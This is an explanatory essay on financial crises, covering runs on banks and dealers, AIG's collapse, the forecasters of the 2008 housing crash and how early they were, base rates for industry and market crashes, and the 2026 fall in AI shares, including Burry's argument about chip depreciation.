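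Deposit insurance removes the reason for a run, because a saver who is sure of being paid need not care how many others withdraw. The bank then need not sell its investments early, even if it is insolvent. Diamond and Dybvig wrote when the thrifts were in deep trouble, and they mention an aborted run on Hartford Federal, a Connecticut thrift, in February 1982.

Few firms that borrow from professional lenders have all their loans fall due on the same day. Morgan Stanley, for example, had short-term debt falling due on almost every day of February and March 2009. *Dynamic Debt Runs* (He and Xiong, 2009) models a firm of this kind, whose assets have a value V that changes unpredictably and everyone can see. Whenever a loan matures, the lender either takes the money or renews and is then locked in for a while. If too many lenders leave and the firm's emergency credit lines fail, it has to sell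 its assets at a discount.

A lender's decision today depends on what lenders whose loans mature later will do. Suppose he expects them to leave as soon as V drops below 100. He will renew only if V is far enough above 100 that it probably won't drop that low before he can get out, say at 104. But the others reason in the same way, so they will leave at 104, and he now needs perhaps 106. The steps shrink, and the lenders settle on one threshold, V*:

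renew if V ≥ V*; leave if V < V*.

He and Xiong call this a "rat race". It can push V* well above the firm's debts, so that lenders run while the firm is still solvent. V* is higher when V is more volatile or the assets are harder to sell, and usually when the loans are shorter. If V is volatile enough, lenders may run even on a firm that could repay everyone from a forced sale today, because it might not be able to next month. For the same reason, He and Xiong warn in the published version of *Dynamic Debt Runs* that longer loans can make runs worse in volatile conditions, since a lender who renews is locked in while more of the other lenders' loans come up for renewal.

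A firm with short-term loans should never spend any time insolvent if V* is above its debts and everyone can see V, because its lenders would already have left. It can survive insolvency only if its lenders overestimate V, as New Century's did for a few quarters, or do not act on what they know.

### How alert lenders really are

Bank depositors have often been much slower to react than these models assume. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses the accounts of about 37,000 American banks between 1863 and 2024, of which more than 5,000 failed. Bad loans typically began to rise several years before a failure, and the bank came to rely more on expensive borrowing. Banks in the worst 5% for both insolvency risk and reliance on such borrowing had a more than 25% chance of failing within three years. That is at least ten times the average, but many of these very weak banks were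 still open three years later.

Deposit insurance clearly reduced the loss of deposits before a bank failed. Deposits at failing banks fell by an average of 13% between the last set of accounts and the failure before insurance existed, and by only 2% since. Yet most of the banks that failed in the earlier period, including those that suffered runs, were probably insolvent already. Their assets brought in only 52% of book value on average. Runs on solvent banks can account for less than 8% of the failures if failure itself destroyed no value. The figure rises to 22% if failure destroyed a fifth of a bank's value.

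This is the best evidence that uninsured lenders can leave their money in an insolvent firm for some time. It is weaker support for the claim that a healthy-looking firm is secretly insolvent, because Correia and colleagues predicted the failures from ordinary published accounts, where any depositor could have seen the weakness.

A run is also less likely to destroy a bank than the two-outcome model suggests. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used newspaper reports to identify 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934, and more of the banks survived than failed. Of the banks that suffered a run, 59% of those in the financially weakest tenth failed, while those in the strongest tenth seldom did. Survivors borrowed from other banks, found new capital or, in 28% of cases, temporarily stopped paying out. Of 53 runs that began with a false rumour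 or a misunderstanding, 11% ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent.

The dealer with assets of 100 would therefore have had a better chance of surviving than the one with 90, even with the same cash. But small banks before 1934 could close for a few weeks and reopen. A modern securities dealer that stops making payments for one day is usually bankrupt, so those banks' survival rates probably overstate the chances of firms like Lehman.

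### AIG and the cost of a downgrade

Some contracts require a firm to hand over cash if its credit rating falls. A firm with such contracts can look sound for as long as the rating agencies delay a downgrade, then need billions of dollars within a day or two. AIG was the largest example in 2008.

Like MBIA, AIG had sold credit default swaps on CDOs, but it also had to post collateral when the CDOs lost value or its own credit rating fell. Suppose a firm has guaranteed bonds with a face value of $100 billion that now trade at $80 billion. Under its contracts, it must post collateral for any fall in value beyond the first $15 billion while it is rated AA, or beyond the first $5 billion if it is rated A. A downgrade from AA to A would raise the collateral it owes from $5 billion to $15 billion, even if the price of the bonds hasn't changed.

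AIG's life insurers also drained its cash. They had lent out securities in return for cash and invested that cash in mortgage bonds. The borrowers could return the securities and ask for their cash back, but the bonds had lost value and were hard to sell. According to *Financial Crisis* (2011), a review by the US Congress's auditing agency, GAO, AIG used an estimated $9.3 billion in July and August 2008 to support its life insurers and meet collateral calls.

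On 15 September, the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the rating agencies downgraded AIG. The company immediately needed another $20 billion to post collateral and make payments on contracts that the other parties could now end. More and more firms refused to trade with it, and state regulators stopped its insurance subsidiaries from lending to the parent company. On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. The government eventually made $182.3 billion available.

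The rescue loan then threatened AIG's rating by adding to the company's debts. In November the Treasury bought $40 billion of preferred shares so that AIG could repay part of the loan and avoid another downgrade. A rating agency has a reason to delay a downgrade that it knows may bankrupt a firm, but the longer it waits, the more cash the firm may need when the downgrade comes.

Even so, AIG's losses were not hidden for long. Rumours of a large write-down were moving its share price in October 2007, and in February 2008 it disclosed that its auditor had found a serious weakness in how it valued its swaps. It was downgraded in May and again in September, about seven months after the disclosure. It is unclear from GAO's account whether AIG was insolvent at fair value during those months, and a demand for $20 billion in cash could have made it fail even if it was solvent.

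### Shares fall before lenders run

Shareholders take the first losses, so a bank's share price should reflect trouble before its lenders react. In *Banking Crises without Panics*, Baron, Verner and Xiong (2020) tested this with bank share prices from 46 countries between 1870 and 2016. They defined a panic as a sudden, severe withdrawal of funding from a significant part of a country's banking system, and dated each one from written accounts.

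Panics made banking crises worse, but investors had usually seen large losses before the panic began. In 69 of the 93 crises that included a panic and had dates to compare, bank shares had already fallen 30% from their peak before the month in which the panic began. In 19, the panic came first. The average gap was 7.5 months. By the month before the panic, bank shares had on average lost 36% of their value, more than half of what they would eventually lose.

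In the United States, shareholders reacted well before lenders did. Bank shares peaked in January 2007 and had fallen 30% by February 2008, but the extra interest that banks charged one another rose by less than a percentage point before the panic began in September 2008. Between January 2008 and the week before Lehman's bankruptcy, its shares did 67% worse than the broad stock market, while its bonds did only 3% worse than investors would normally have expected. Lenders lose nothing until the shareholders' money has gone, so they may see little reason to act until shortly before the firm fails, and then many act at once.

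The comparison covers only crises, so it cannot show how often a fall in bank shares leads to a panic. Another part of the study suggests that most large falls don't, since 109 of the 143 occasions when a country's bank shares lost more than 30% in a year passed without one. Three years after those 109 falls, output was 2.8% lower than it would otherwise have been, compared with 4.9% lower where there was also a panic.

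Of the banking crises that earlier historians had identified, 32.8% had no panic. Such crises were rare in the nineteenth century and became more common after the Second World War, as governments took on more responsibility for banks. Japan's crisis went on for about six years before a panic began. Most major Japanese banks were thought to be close to insolvency from the early 1990s, but creditors trusted the government to protect them until autumn 1997, when two securities firms and a large regional bank collapsed.

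Canada had no banking panic in the 1930s, and only one of its banks failed during the Depression. Research cited by Baron and colleagues found that the large Canadian banks were insolvent at market prices but stayed open because regulators were lenient and depositors believed the government would back the banks. The Bank of Montreal, the largest, may have had more than 40% of its loans in trouble. Shareholders recognized the losses, since bank share prices fell heavily.

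## People who forecast the US housing crash, and how early they were

A few economists and investors warned of the US housing crash years before bank shareholders reacted to it, and shareholders reacted before most lenders did. People who defend an overdue forecast often cite these forecasters, especially Michael Burry, who bet against subprime mortgages from 2005 and seemed to be wrong for more than a year.

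These forecasters had to wait for house prices to fall, then for mortgage securities to lose value, and finally for the firms that owned the securities to fail. Forbearance didn't lengthen the wait for house prices to fall, because buyers really were paying more each year until 2006. It could have lengthened the later waits, since dealers could quote generous prices for the securities, and creditors or regulators could tolerate weak firms. A forecast made four years before house prices fell is therefore not evidence that insolvent firms survived for four years.

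### Baker and Shiller

Dean Baker, an economist at CEPR, published his warning, *The Run-Up in Home Prices*, in August 2002. Baker (2002) pointed out that house prices had risen nearly 30% more than inflation since 1995, after decades of roughly keeping pace with it. Rents had risen only about 10% more than inflation, and a record 9.1% of rental homes stood empty. If Americans had wanted more housing, rents should have climbed about as fast as prices, so he concluded that many buyers were paying more because they expected to resell at a profit. Cheap credit did not explain the gap either. The real cost of borrowing had risen from 4.5% in 1993 to 5.3%, because mortgage rates had fallen only from 7.2% to 6.4% while inflation had fallen from 2.7% to 1.1%.

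Baker predicted that prices would fall by 11% to 22%, that defaults would surge and that the financial system might come under serious stress. A 22% fall would have returned prices to their old relationship with inflation, and an 11% fall would have taken them about halfway. He gave no date but thought weak demand for rented homes could set off the collapse. He repeated the warning in October 2003 in *An Analysis of The Harvard Center's Case Against the Housing Bubble* (Baker, 2003), which answered a study that called the market sound, and again in a June 2004 statement for the Institute for Public Accuracy.

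House prices kept rising until 2006. According to Baker's *The US Housing Bubble*, they had outpaced inflation by more than 30% by 2002 and by more than 70% at the peak. Anyone who ignored him in 2002 and sold at the peak therefore gained about another 31% after inflation (1.70 ÷ 1.30). Prices then fell about 30% in three years, so someone who had bought in 2002 and not sold was somewhat worse off in real terms.

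Baker acted on his forecast. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *These prophets of economic doom are worried about another collapse* reports that he and his wife sold their Washington apartment in 2004, about two years before local prices began to fall. He had also moved out of shares a couple of years before the dot-com crash of March 2000. Being early cost him some profit but could not ruin him, because someone who has sold a home pays nothing to wait for prices to fall.

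Robert Shiller, a Yale economist, relied partly on what buyers told him. In 1988 he and Karl Case surveyed people who had just bought homes, and prices in many coastal cities then dropped sharply. They repeated the survey in 2003, according to *Reasonable People Did Disagree*, Gerardi, Foote and Willen's review of what economists wrote during the boom. Buyers in Milwaukee expected prices to rise 11.7% a year for ten years, and buyers in San Francisco 15.7%. At the San Francisco rate, a $300,000 house would cost about $1.3 million after ten years. One commentator suggested at the time that some respondents may not have understood compound growth. Case and Shiller's income figures were less alarming, since prices had stayed in line with incomes in all but eight states.

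In 2005 Shiller told the magazine Barron's that the housing market felt like the stock market in the autumn of 1999, shortly before that bubble burst. He named no date, but the comparison suggested that the housing boom would end soon. House prices peaked about a year later.

### Burry's swaps

Burry, who ran the Californian hedge fund firm Scion Capital, read the documents that sellers of mortgage bonds had to file. In *Missteps to Mayhem*, a lecture at Vanderbilt University, Burry (2011) recalled that by the summer of 2005 interest-only loans often made up more than 40% of a subprime pool, compared with 10% a year earlier. Then lenders began to promote loans like IndyMac's, on which borrowers could pay very little each month. Burry reasoned that credit could hardly get easier, so house prices were about to lose their main support. Most of the new loans had low "teaser" rates that would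 expire within about two years, and he expected the crisis to start no later than 2007.

He bought credit default swaps on the lower tranches of these pools. Banks turned him down at first, but he made his first trades with Deutsche Bank in June 2005. He eventually held swaps on about $1.8 billion of mortgage bonds and $6.6 billion of company debt, including debt issued by AIG, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

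Waiting cost Burry money in two ways, one of which was the premium on his swaps. In August 2006, insuring $10,000 of low-rated subprime bonds cost about $217 a year, according to a New York Times article reposted on a trading forum (ByLoSellHi, 2007, *The Winners & The Losers of The Subprime Blowup*). At that price, swaps on $1.8 billion would have cost $39 million a year, between 5% and 6% of the $700 million that Scion managed. Burry probably paid more, because he bought most of his swaps before the price of protection fell in 2006.

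That drop also reduced the value of the swaps he already owned. Suppose a fund pays 2.5% a year to insure $100 million of bonds for another four years, and a new buyer can now get the same protection for 2%. The fund is paying $500,000 a year more than the new buyer would, so its swap is worth about −$2 million, even if the bonds are just as likely to default as before. The banks that sold Burry his swaps also decided what they were worth. He had agreed to this to reassure his investors, and later compared it to buying shares from a short seller and letting the short seller set their price.

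Scion Capital's *Third Quarter Letter* (2006), dated 5 October, reported that Burry's main fund had lost 17.36% in nine months, nearly all of it on the swaps, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies had gained 8.53%. Meanwhile, the mortgages were going bad. Burry compared the loans in serious trouble (at least 60 days late, bankrupt, in foreclosure or repossessed) with the cushion below the bonds he had insured. For the lowest-rated of these bonds, there were $147 of troubled loans for every $100 of cushion.

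The cushion was not yet gone, because a lender recovers part of each bad loan by selling the house. The share of the cushion that the troubled loans would use up is roughly

ratio of troubled loans to cushion × share of each loan lost.

Lenders had recently been losing 30% to 45% of each defaulted loan. At a 45% loss rate, the troubled loans would have used up 66% of the cushion, and the bonds would still have been paid in full if no more borrowers had fallen behind, so the banks' low marks don't prove bad faith. Protection should have become more expensive as the cushion shrank, but it became cheaper through most of 2006.

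Burry told his investors that he had never expected the trade to work within a year, since even loans that default immediately take about a year to produce a loss. Most of the loans behind the bonds he had bet against would move to higher interest rates in six to twelve months, and he promised his investors a profit during 2007.

Many of the investors wanted their money back before then. Burry moved the mortgage swaps into a "side pocket", a separate account that nobody could leave until he closed the positions, and some investors were furious. He cut salaries, laid off staff, closed his Hong Kong office and considered liquidating the fund in December 2006. To raise cash, he sold swaps insuring billions of dollars of company debt, many for less than $100,000 per $100 million insured.

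By the end of February 2007, insuring $10,000 of low-rated subprime bonds cost almost $2,000, and Scion's funds had gained about 20% in two months. Burry says the banks kept undervaluing his swaps until late June. He says Goldman Sachs had itself started betting against mortgages in December 2006 and wanted to buy more protection cheaply. In an email later released by Senator Levin's subcommittee, a Goldman executive proposed "killing the shorts". This episode is the clearest sign of deliberate mispricing in Burry's story, and it lasted about six months at most.

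Scion's main funds earned more than 130% after fees in 2007, according to MarketWatch's *Scion Capital Shuts Asian Funds to Focus on U.S.* $100 invested in the fund at the start of 2006 was worth about $83 at the end of that year and about $190 a year later.

Burry's bets on large companies took longer. He says he told his staff in April 2005 that a downgrade would trigger demands for collateral and bring down AIG, as it did in September 2008. By early 2008 he had cut his swaps on company debt from more than $6.7 billion to $800 million, partly because he was forced to sell and partly because he expected governments to intervene.

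### Paulson and Roubini

John Paulson, a New York hedge fund manager, made far more money than Burry, largely because he started later. He and his colleague Paolo Pellegrini calculated that, after inflation, house prices had risen 1.4% a year between 1975 and 2000 and more than 7% a year over the next five years. They concluded that prices had to fall by almost 40% to return to their trend. Those growth rates alone imply a fall of only about 24%, so they must have assumed that prices were already above trend in 2000.

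Paulson also studied the loans, and in Naked Capitalism's *Paulson Denies Culpability in Crisis, Yet Even Bear Turned Down His Deals* (2011), he recalls finding in 2005 and early 2006 that subprime loans had "no underwriting standards at all". In January 2006 the subprime lender Ameriquest agreed to pay $325 million to settle an inquiry into its lending, which convinced him that the problem was widespread, according to a profile quoted by Columbia Journalism Review. He started two funds in mid-2006 to bet against mortgages. He told NYU Stern that he bet against the lower tranches of subprime pools because they paid little more than US Treasury bonds. One of the funds gained 590% in 2007.

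The same trade would have been dangerous if started much earlier. A $100 million fund that insured $1 billion of bonds at the August 2006 price would have paid $21.7 million a year and run out of money after about four and a half years. If it had started when Baker published his warning, it would have spent almost everything by the time subprime bond prices began to fall, and its investors would almost certainly have left long before then.

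Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, said in August 2006 that the United States would be in recession in 2007. In September he told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that homeowners would default and that losses on mortgage bonds could cripple banks, hedge funds, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. House prices had already stopped rising, so he was mainly forecasting the consequences. The recession officially began in December 2007, the last month of the year he had named.

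The table shows approximately how long each person waited after their warning or first bet, using mid-2006 as the peak of house prices and January 2007, when the ABX index began to fall, as the start of the decline in subprime bonds.

| Forecaster | Warning or first bet | Wait for house prices to peak | Wait for subprime bonds to fall | Wait for Lehman to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | August 2002 | 4 years | 4 years 5 months | 6 years 1 month |
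| Burry | May 2005 | 1 year | 1 year 8 months | 3 years 4 months |
| Shiller | June 2005 | 1 year | 1 year 7 months | 3 years 3 months |
| Paulson | Mid-2006 | None | 6 months | 2 years 2 months |
| Roubini | September 2006 | None | 4 months | 2 years |

Baker waited much longer than Roubini because house prices kept rising for four years after his warning. After prices started falling, every forecaster in the table had to wait about six months for subprime bonds to drop and a little over two years for Lehman to fail.

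Dalton Investments, a Los Angeles hedge fund firm, had been shorting subprime lenders for about two years when shares in New Century, a subprime lender, fell 90% in March 2007, according to The New York Sun's *Subprime Collapse Helps Short Sellers*. New Century was probably solvent for most of those two years. Warnings about a firm already in trouble often came true quickly. Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst, warned in the autumn of 2007 that Citigroup urgently needed capital, and the Treasury supplied it a year later. Ackman's warning about MBIA took five and a half years to come true, but MBIA was almost certainly solvent when he made it.

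### Why knowing was not enough

If some investors knew that mortgage bonds were overpriced, their bets against the bonds should have corrected the price. In 1997 the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why this can fail. Professional investors mostly manage other people's money, and clients who see a loss cannot tell whether the manager is early or simply wrong. Many of them withdraw. In a simplified form of the model, for a fund that puts all its money into one trade,

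money left = money at the start − a × loss,

where a measures how strongly clients react. If a is 1, the fund just bears its loss. If a is 3, clients withdraw another $2 for every $1 lost. A $100 million fund that loses 20% then has $40 million left instead of $80 million, and has to close half of its remaining position just when the price is most wrong and the trade most attractive. Managers who foresee this bet less in the first place, so the wrong price lasts longer.

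Burry came close to this outcome in December 2006. Without the side pocket he might have had to sell his mortgage swaps a month or two before they became valuable, as he did with many of his company swaps. Ackman also lost investors while he waited for MBIA to fall, but Baker had no clients who could force him out.

Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier described a different problem in 2003. In their model, traders discover one after another that an asset is overpriced, and none of them knows how many others have found out. No single trader is big enough to burst the bubble, which ends only when enough of them sell. Until then, holding the asset is profitable, so a trader who knows that it is overpriced will keep it as long as

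chance of a crash × loss in a crash < extra gain from holding on.

Suppose the asset earns 10% a year more than a safe investment, or about 0.83% a month, and a crash would cut its price by 30%. Holding it for another month is profitable on average if the chance of a crash in that month is below 2.8%, equivalent to about 29% over a year. A trader who is certain that a crash is coming can therefore still sensibly hold the asset if he doubts that the crash will come this month, so a bubble can last long after traders recognize it.

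Neither theory requires anyone to hide a loss, so these delays say nothing about how long an insolvent firm can last.

### What people could have known

Abreu and Brunnermeier's theory would fit the banks well if their staff had seen the crash coming and kept buying mortgage bonds anyway. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong (2014) tested whether such people expected a crash by looking at their own home purchases. They compared mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation to lawyers and to analysts who covered other industries. Someone who expected a housing crash should have sold their house or at least put off buying a bigger one. The securitisation managers were no more likely than the others to do either, and some groups of them bought more eagerly during the boom. People may keep a house they think is overpriced because moving is expensive, but that doesn't explain why these managers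 were buying second homes or larger ones. Most of them probably shared the general optimism.

Baker has argued that the bubble was easy to see. In October 2008 Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that people were not clever enough to see such events far in advance. Baker replied in *Greenspan Says, 'Who Could Have Known?'* (Common Dreams, 2008) that the summer of 2002 had been early enough. Gerardi and colleagues disagree. They found that most economists who studied house prices between 2004 and 2006 took no firm position, and that several respected researchers thought the prices were justified.

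The best-known optimists, Charles Himmelberg, Christopher Mayer and Todd Sinai, argued in 2005 that Baker's comparison of prices with rents left out most of the cost of owning a home. Their yearly cost of owning, as a share of the price, is

interest + property tax − tax savings + maintenance + allowance for risk − expected rise in price.

Suppose that each year a homeowner's costs, as a share of the house's price, are 5% for interest, 1.5% for property tax, 2.5% for maintenance and 2% for risk, offset by tax savings of 2% and an expected price rise of 4%. Owning then costs 5% a year, so the house should sell for 20 times its yearly rent (1 ÷ 0.05). If interest falls to 4% and nothing else changes, the fair price rises to 25 times rent, so cheaper credit could in principle justify much of the boom. However, if interest stays at 5% and buyers expect price rises of 2% instead of 4%, the cost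 of owning rises from 5% to 7% and the fair price drops to about 14 times rent, a fall of 29%. Himmelberg and his co-authors based the expected rise in each city on its average over the previous 25 years, which seemed prudent but turned out far too optimistic.

Gerardi and colleagues write that Paulson and Pellegrini's belief that prices had to return to their trend would have earned "a zero on an undergraduate finance exam", because academic finance gives little support to reversals on that scale. Some pessimists also had the wrong explanation. Paul Krugman wrote in August 2005 that bubbles form on the coasts, where it is hard to build, but the most extreme booms and busts were in Phoenix and Las Vegas, which have plenty of land.

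This is a fair defence of people who failed to predict house prices in 2005, but a weaker one of the people who made the loans. Gerardi and colleagues note that investors already understood how badly subprime loans would do if prices fell. Slides from the period by the hedge fund Corriente Capital reproduce estimates by the bank UBS that losses on a pool would range from 1.5% to about 12%, depending on the scenario. By the autumn of 2006 prices had stopped rising and monthly reports showed borrowers falling behind, so investors no longer needed a forecast to be pessimistic. Subprime bonds stayed expensive for only a few more months.

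Forecasters may also remember their forecasts as better than they were. Burry said in 2011 that he had seen "financial Armageddon looming", with housing as the trigger. But in October 2006 he assured his investors that he was not betting on "housing Armageddon", only on the worst 5% or so of the loans made in 2005, and that his swaps could pay even if shares did not fall. He had good reason to sound moderate to frightened clients, and his swaps on AIG and other large companies suggest that he feared a wider crisis. Both accounts give the date 2007.

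David Einhorn, who correctly doubted Lehman's accounts in 2008, had earlier misjudged New Century. He joined its board in 2006, when its shares were worth about $40. By the time he resigned in March 2007, they had fallen to $3.87, according to the article that ByLoSellHi reposted. His fund lost about $126 million on the 3.5 million shares it still owned.

### People who had warned for decades

Some of those who foresaw the 2008 crisis had been predicting crashes for much of their careers. IMD's *What do those who foresaw the 2008 financial crisis expect today?* (2025) notes that Gary Shilling, the economist whose 1993 column contains the earliest known version of the saying about irrational markets, was forecasting severe slumps as early as 1969. It calls his 2008 forecast accurate, and he may well have had good reasons for it. But the article covers only seven forecasters, all of whom were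 right about 2008, so it cannot show how often such warnings come true.

Seven American recessions began between 1969 and 2007. Someone who predicted every month during those years that a recession would start within two years would have been right about a third of the time. They would have been right throughout 2006 and 2007 without knowing anything about mortgages. Burry took a greater risk of being wrong, because he told his investors in his letter to expect their reward in 2007.

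## How often booming sectors crash, and how forecasts of an AI crash have fared

Judging how likely a predicted crash is requires a base rate, the proportion of similar past cases that ended in a crash. For AI, the closest cases are earlier industries whose share prices soared.

### Industries whose shares doubled

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that anyone can recognize a bubble before it bursts. He defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and says nobody has shown the decline to be predictable. Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested this in *Bubbles for Fama* (2018), using American industries from 1928 to 2012. They found 40 booms in which an industry's shares had returned at least 100% in two years and beaten the whole market by at least 100 percentage points. A crash, defined as a fall in the shares of 40% or more from any point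 in the next two years, followed 21 of them.

Fama was right about average returns. The 21 industries that crashed lost 42% over the two years and the other 19 gained 46%, so an investor who bought all 40 would have roughly broken even. But a boom made a crash much more likely than usual, and steeper booms crashed more often.

| Rise in two years | Booms | Crashed within two years | Rough chance per year |
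|---|---|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | – | 14% | 7% |
| 50% or more | 168 | 20% | 11% |
| 75% or more | 77 | 36% | 20% |
| 100% or more | 40 | 53% | 31% |
| 125% or more | 21 | 76% | 51% |
| 150% or more | 15 | 80% | 55% |

The last column assumes that the chance of a crash, c, is the same in both years. An industry then gets through two years without a crash with probability (1 − c)², so for the 40 booms

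(1 − c)² = 19 ÷ 40, which gives c = 31%.

The real risk was probably less evenly spread. In 19 of the 21 crashes, prices peaked within a year of the month when the industry first qualified. The two-year limit exaggerates this pattern, because an industry that peaks in the 23rd month has hardly any time left to lose 40%. The figures also don't directly measure the risk in the third year or the fifth. The 40 booms were not all independent, since four of the crashes followed booms of 1928 and 1929, and five followed booms that qualified between March 1999 and August 2000. Outside the United States, however, Greenwood and colleagues found nearly the same proportion, with 53 crashes after 107 booms.

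If the 31% annual chance of a crash did hold for longer, a boom would have about a one in three chance of lasting three years without one. Chance alone could therefore explain why a predicted crash is three years late, without any hidden insolvencies.

Even correct warnings came early. The industries that crashed rose by another 30% on average after they first qualified, and took six months to peak. Computer hardware shares qualified in March 1999, rose another 113% over 17 months and then fell by 68%. Other industries did not crash within the two-year period. Healthcare shares had doubled by April 1978 and gained more than 65% a year for the next three years. Construction shares had doubled by October 2003 and rose another 68% by October 2005, a few months before house prices peaked, so a warning about builders in 2003 counts as wrong under the two-year rule. Greenwood and colleagues chose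 a short period so that nobody could call a bubble in 1996 and claim in 2000 to have been right.

They also compared the booms that crashed with those that did not. Before a crash, prices tended to accelerate and swing more widely, newer companies outperformed older ones, and more companies issued new shares. Sales growth did not help distinguish the two groups in the United States, though it helped somewhat abroad. That weakens the common argument that AI shares are safer than those in earlier booms because the companies' revenue is growing so fast.

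### The whole market, and credit booms

Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, are more sceptical of warnings drawn from rising prices. They extended the industry test to 2024, finding 48 booms, and repeated it on data from 1871 to 1938, finding 52. In both periods, prices were flat on average after a boom. They concluded that a boom predicts volatility. Industries that had doubled in a year were unusually likely to crash, but also to boom again. Greenwood and colleagues found no rise in the chance of another boom, perhaps because they looked at gains over two years.

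Goetzmann and colleagues counted the months in which the American stock market as a whole stood well above its level three years earlier, then looked at the next five years.

| Rise in three years | Months | Another rise of the same size | Loss of the whole gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 394 | 144 | 50 |
| 75% or more | 158 | 30 | 29 |
| 100% or more | 65 | 7 | 10 |

The months overlap, so a single episode such as 1929 appears many times, and the bottom row may reflect only one or two events. The test used here is also stricter than a 40% fall. A market that rises from 100 to 200 and then drops to 120 has fallen by 40% but kept a fifth of its gain, so it does not count as a bubble. Goetzmann found similarly low rates in an earlier study of national markets around the world. Of the markets that doubled in one year, adjusted for inflation, 6.9% halved in the next year and 17.2% halved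 within five years.

The industry figures apply to a forecast that AI shares will crash, but someone predicting that the whole stock market will give back its gains should start from the much lower figures for markets.

A forecast of another 2008 is a forecast of a banking crisis, and the base rate for those depends on debt. *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), by Robin Greenwood, Samuel Hanson, Andrei Shleifer and Jakob Sørensen, uses data on 42 countries since 1950. When lending to businesses had grown rapidly for three years and share prices had soared, a financial crisis began within the next three years about 40% of the time. The same was true of household lending and house prices. In normal times the figure was about 7%. Assuming the risk is even across the three years, that is about 16% a year against 2%. The paper measures the total debt of a country's companies or households, so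 borrowing by a few dozen data-centre companies would raise the risk by this measure only if it was large enough to speed up the growth of business debt as a whole.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

AI shares fell steeply in the autumn of 2026. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reports that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost 47.5% of its market value between its record high on 6 October and 20 November. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 17.9%. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public on 19 November at $83 a share. The shares reached $115.10 that day and closed at $88.91 the next.

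Bomey gives several reasons for the fall. Investors doubted that spending on AI could continue, and credit was getting tighter. Voters had backed bans on new data centres. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left after a personal scandal, and Reuters reported that the SEC was investigating the company's accounting. The fall came even though Nvidia's revenue for the latest quarter was $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to the news agency Xinhua, and the company raised its forecast for 2027.

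On 4 December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets for the fourth quarter. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 8% that day, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). Shares in CoreWeave, which rents computers to AI developers, fell 11.8%.

Nvidia's fall was large enough to count as a crash by the 40% rule, but the rule applies to a whole industry, and one company's shares can halve for reasons specific to that company, such as the Huang scandal and the SEC's investigation. Shares in CoreWeave and other AI companies also fell, however, so forecasters who expected investors to lose confidence in AI have some grounds for saying they were right about the autumn of 2026.

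How much credit forecasters of an AI crash can claim depends on when they made their forecasts. Zitron first called AI a bubble in March 2024, 31 months before Nvidia's shares peaked. By 20 November the shares had fallen 47.5% from their peak, enough to cancel an earlier rise of about 90% (1.90 × 0.525 ≈ 1). Anyone who had sold a share for less than 52.5% of the peak price could not have bought it back more cheaply that day.

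### A bet that measured revenue

In mid-2025 a critic of the AI companies who writes as Remmelt bet the trader and forecaster Marcus Abramovitch that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt would pay $5,000 if it did not, and Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if it did. Remmelt would break even on average if the chance of a crash were one in six. He put it at about one in four and Abramovitch put it at about 4%, so each expected to gain on average. Remmelt later lowered his estimate to one in eight, at which he would lose money on average, but he stuck to the bet.

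They defined a crash as a revenue slump in at least two of three businesses, which were OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's data-centre business. By early 2026 that was practically impossible. OpenAI's revenue was $13.1 billion in 2025, and by February 2026 its annualised revenue was about $25 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $1 billion in January 2025 to $14 billion. Both companies had comfortably passed the minimum revenue set for 2025 and had probably passed the 2026 minimum within two months. Even a collapse in Nvidia's sales would have been only one of the two slumps required, so Abramovitch asked for his money with most of the year still to run.

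Remmelt lost a bet that did not test his argument very well. He thought AI companies were spending too much on data centres to sell products that were becoming interchangeable. He expected investors to pull out by 2029, though he thought customers might well keep their subscriptions. In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia's shares lost nearly half their value while its revenue doubled, which was closer to what he had described than to the outcome in the contract. He would have won a bet that Nvidia's shares would fall by 40% before the end of 2026.

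Nobody could dispute the revenue figures, but share prices would have been just as easy to check. Forecasters often choose a measure because it is public, without asking whether it would change if they were right.

Remmelt's wider forecast is still open. In August 2024 he put the chance at 80% or more that within five years investment in AI would drop sharply and AI shares would crash, both for at least three months. He later raised the figure to 90%, cut it to 40% when he saw how much influence technology executives had gained over the American government, and then raised it in steps to 70%. He explained each change and kept the August 2029 deadline, so the forecast can be proved wrong. By early December 2026 the fall in AI shares had lasted two months, and Nvidia's sales did not yet show a drop in investment.

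### Burry on chips and hidden debts

Michael Burry, who waited about two years for his housing bet to pay off, has made two main arguments against the AI boom. One is that technology companies spread the cost of AI computers over too many years. Microsoft and Alphabet now spread the cost of some servers over four to six years. Burry thinks the chips become obsolete much sooner, because Nvidia brings out a new generation every 12 to 18 months. According to Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, Burry estimates that the industry could understate this cost by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, or about $59 billion a year. He has called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era".

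If he is right, a heavily indebted company could be insolvent without anyone seeing it in the accounts. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips with $7 billion of borrowed money and repays $1 billion a year. After two years it owes $5 billion.

| $ billion after two years | Chips last six years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Debt | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Chips less debt | 1.7 | −1.7 |

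If the chips lose their value in three years but the company depreciates them over six, the company is insolvent by $1.7 billion while it reports $1.7 billion of equity. This is the strongest parallel between the AI boom and 2008, because the same gap between book value and fair value hid mortgage lenders' losses. The gap would matter most to companies that borrow to buy chips and rent them out.

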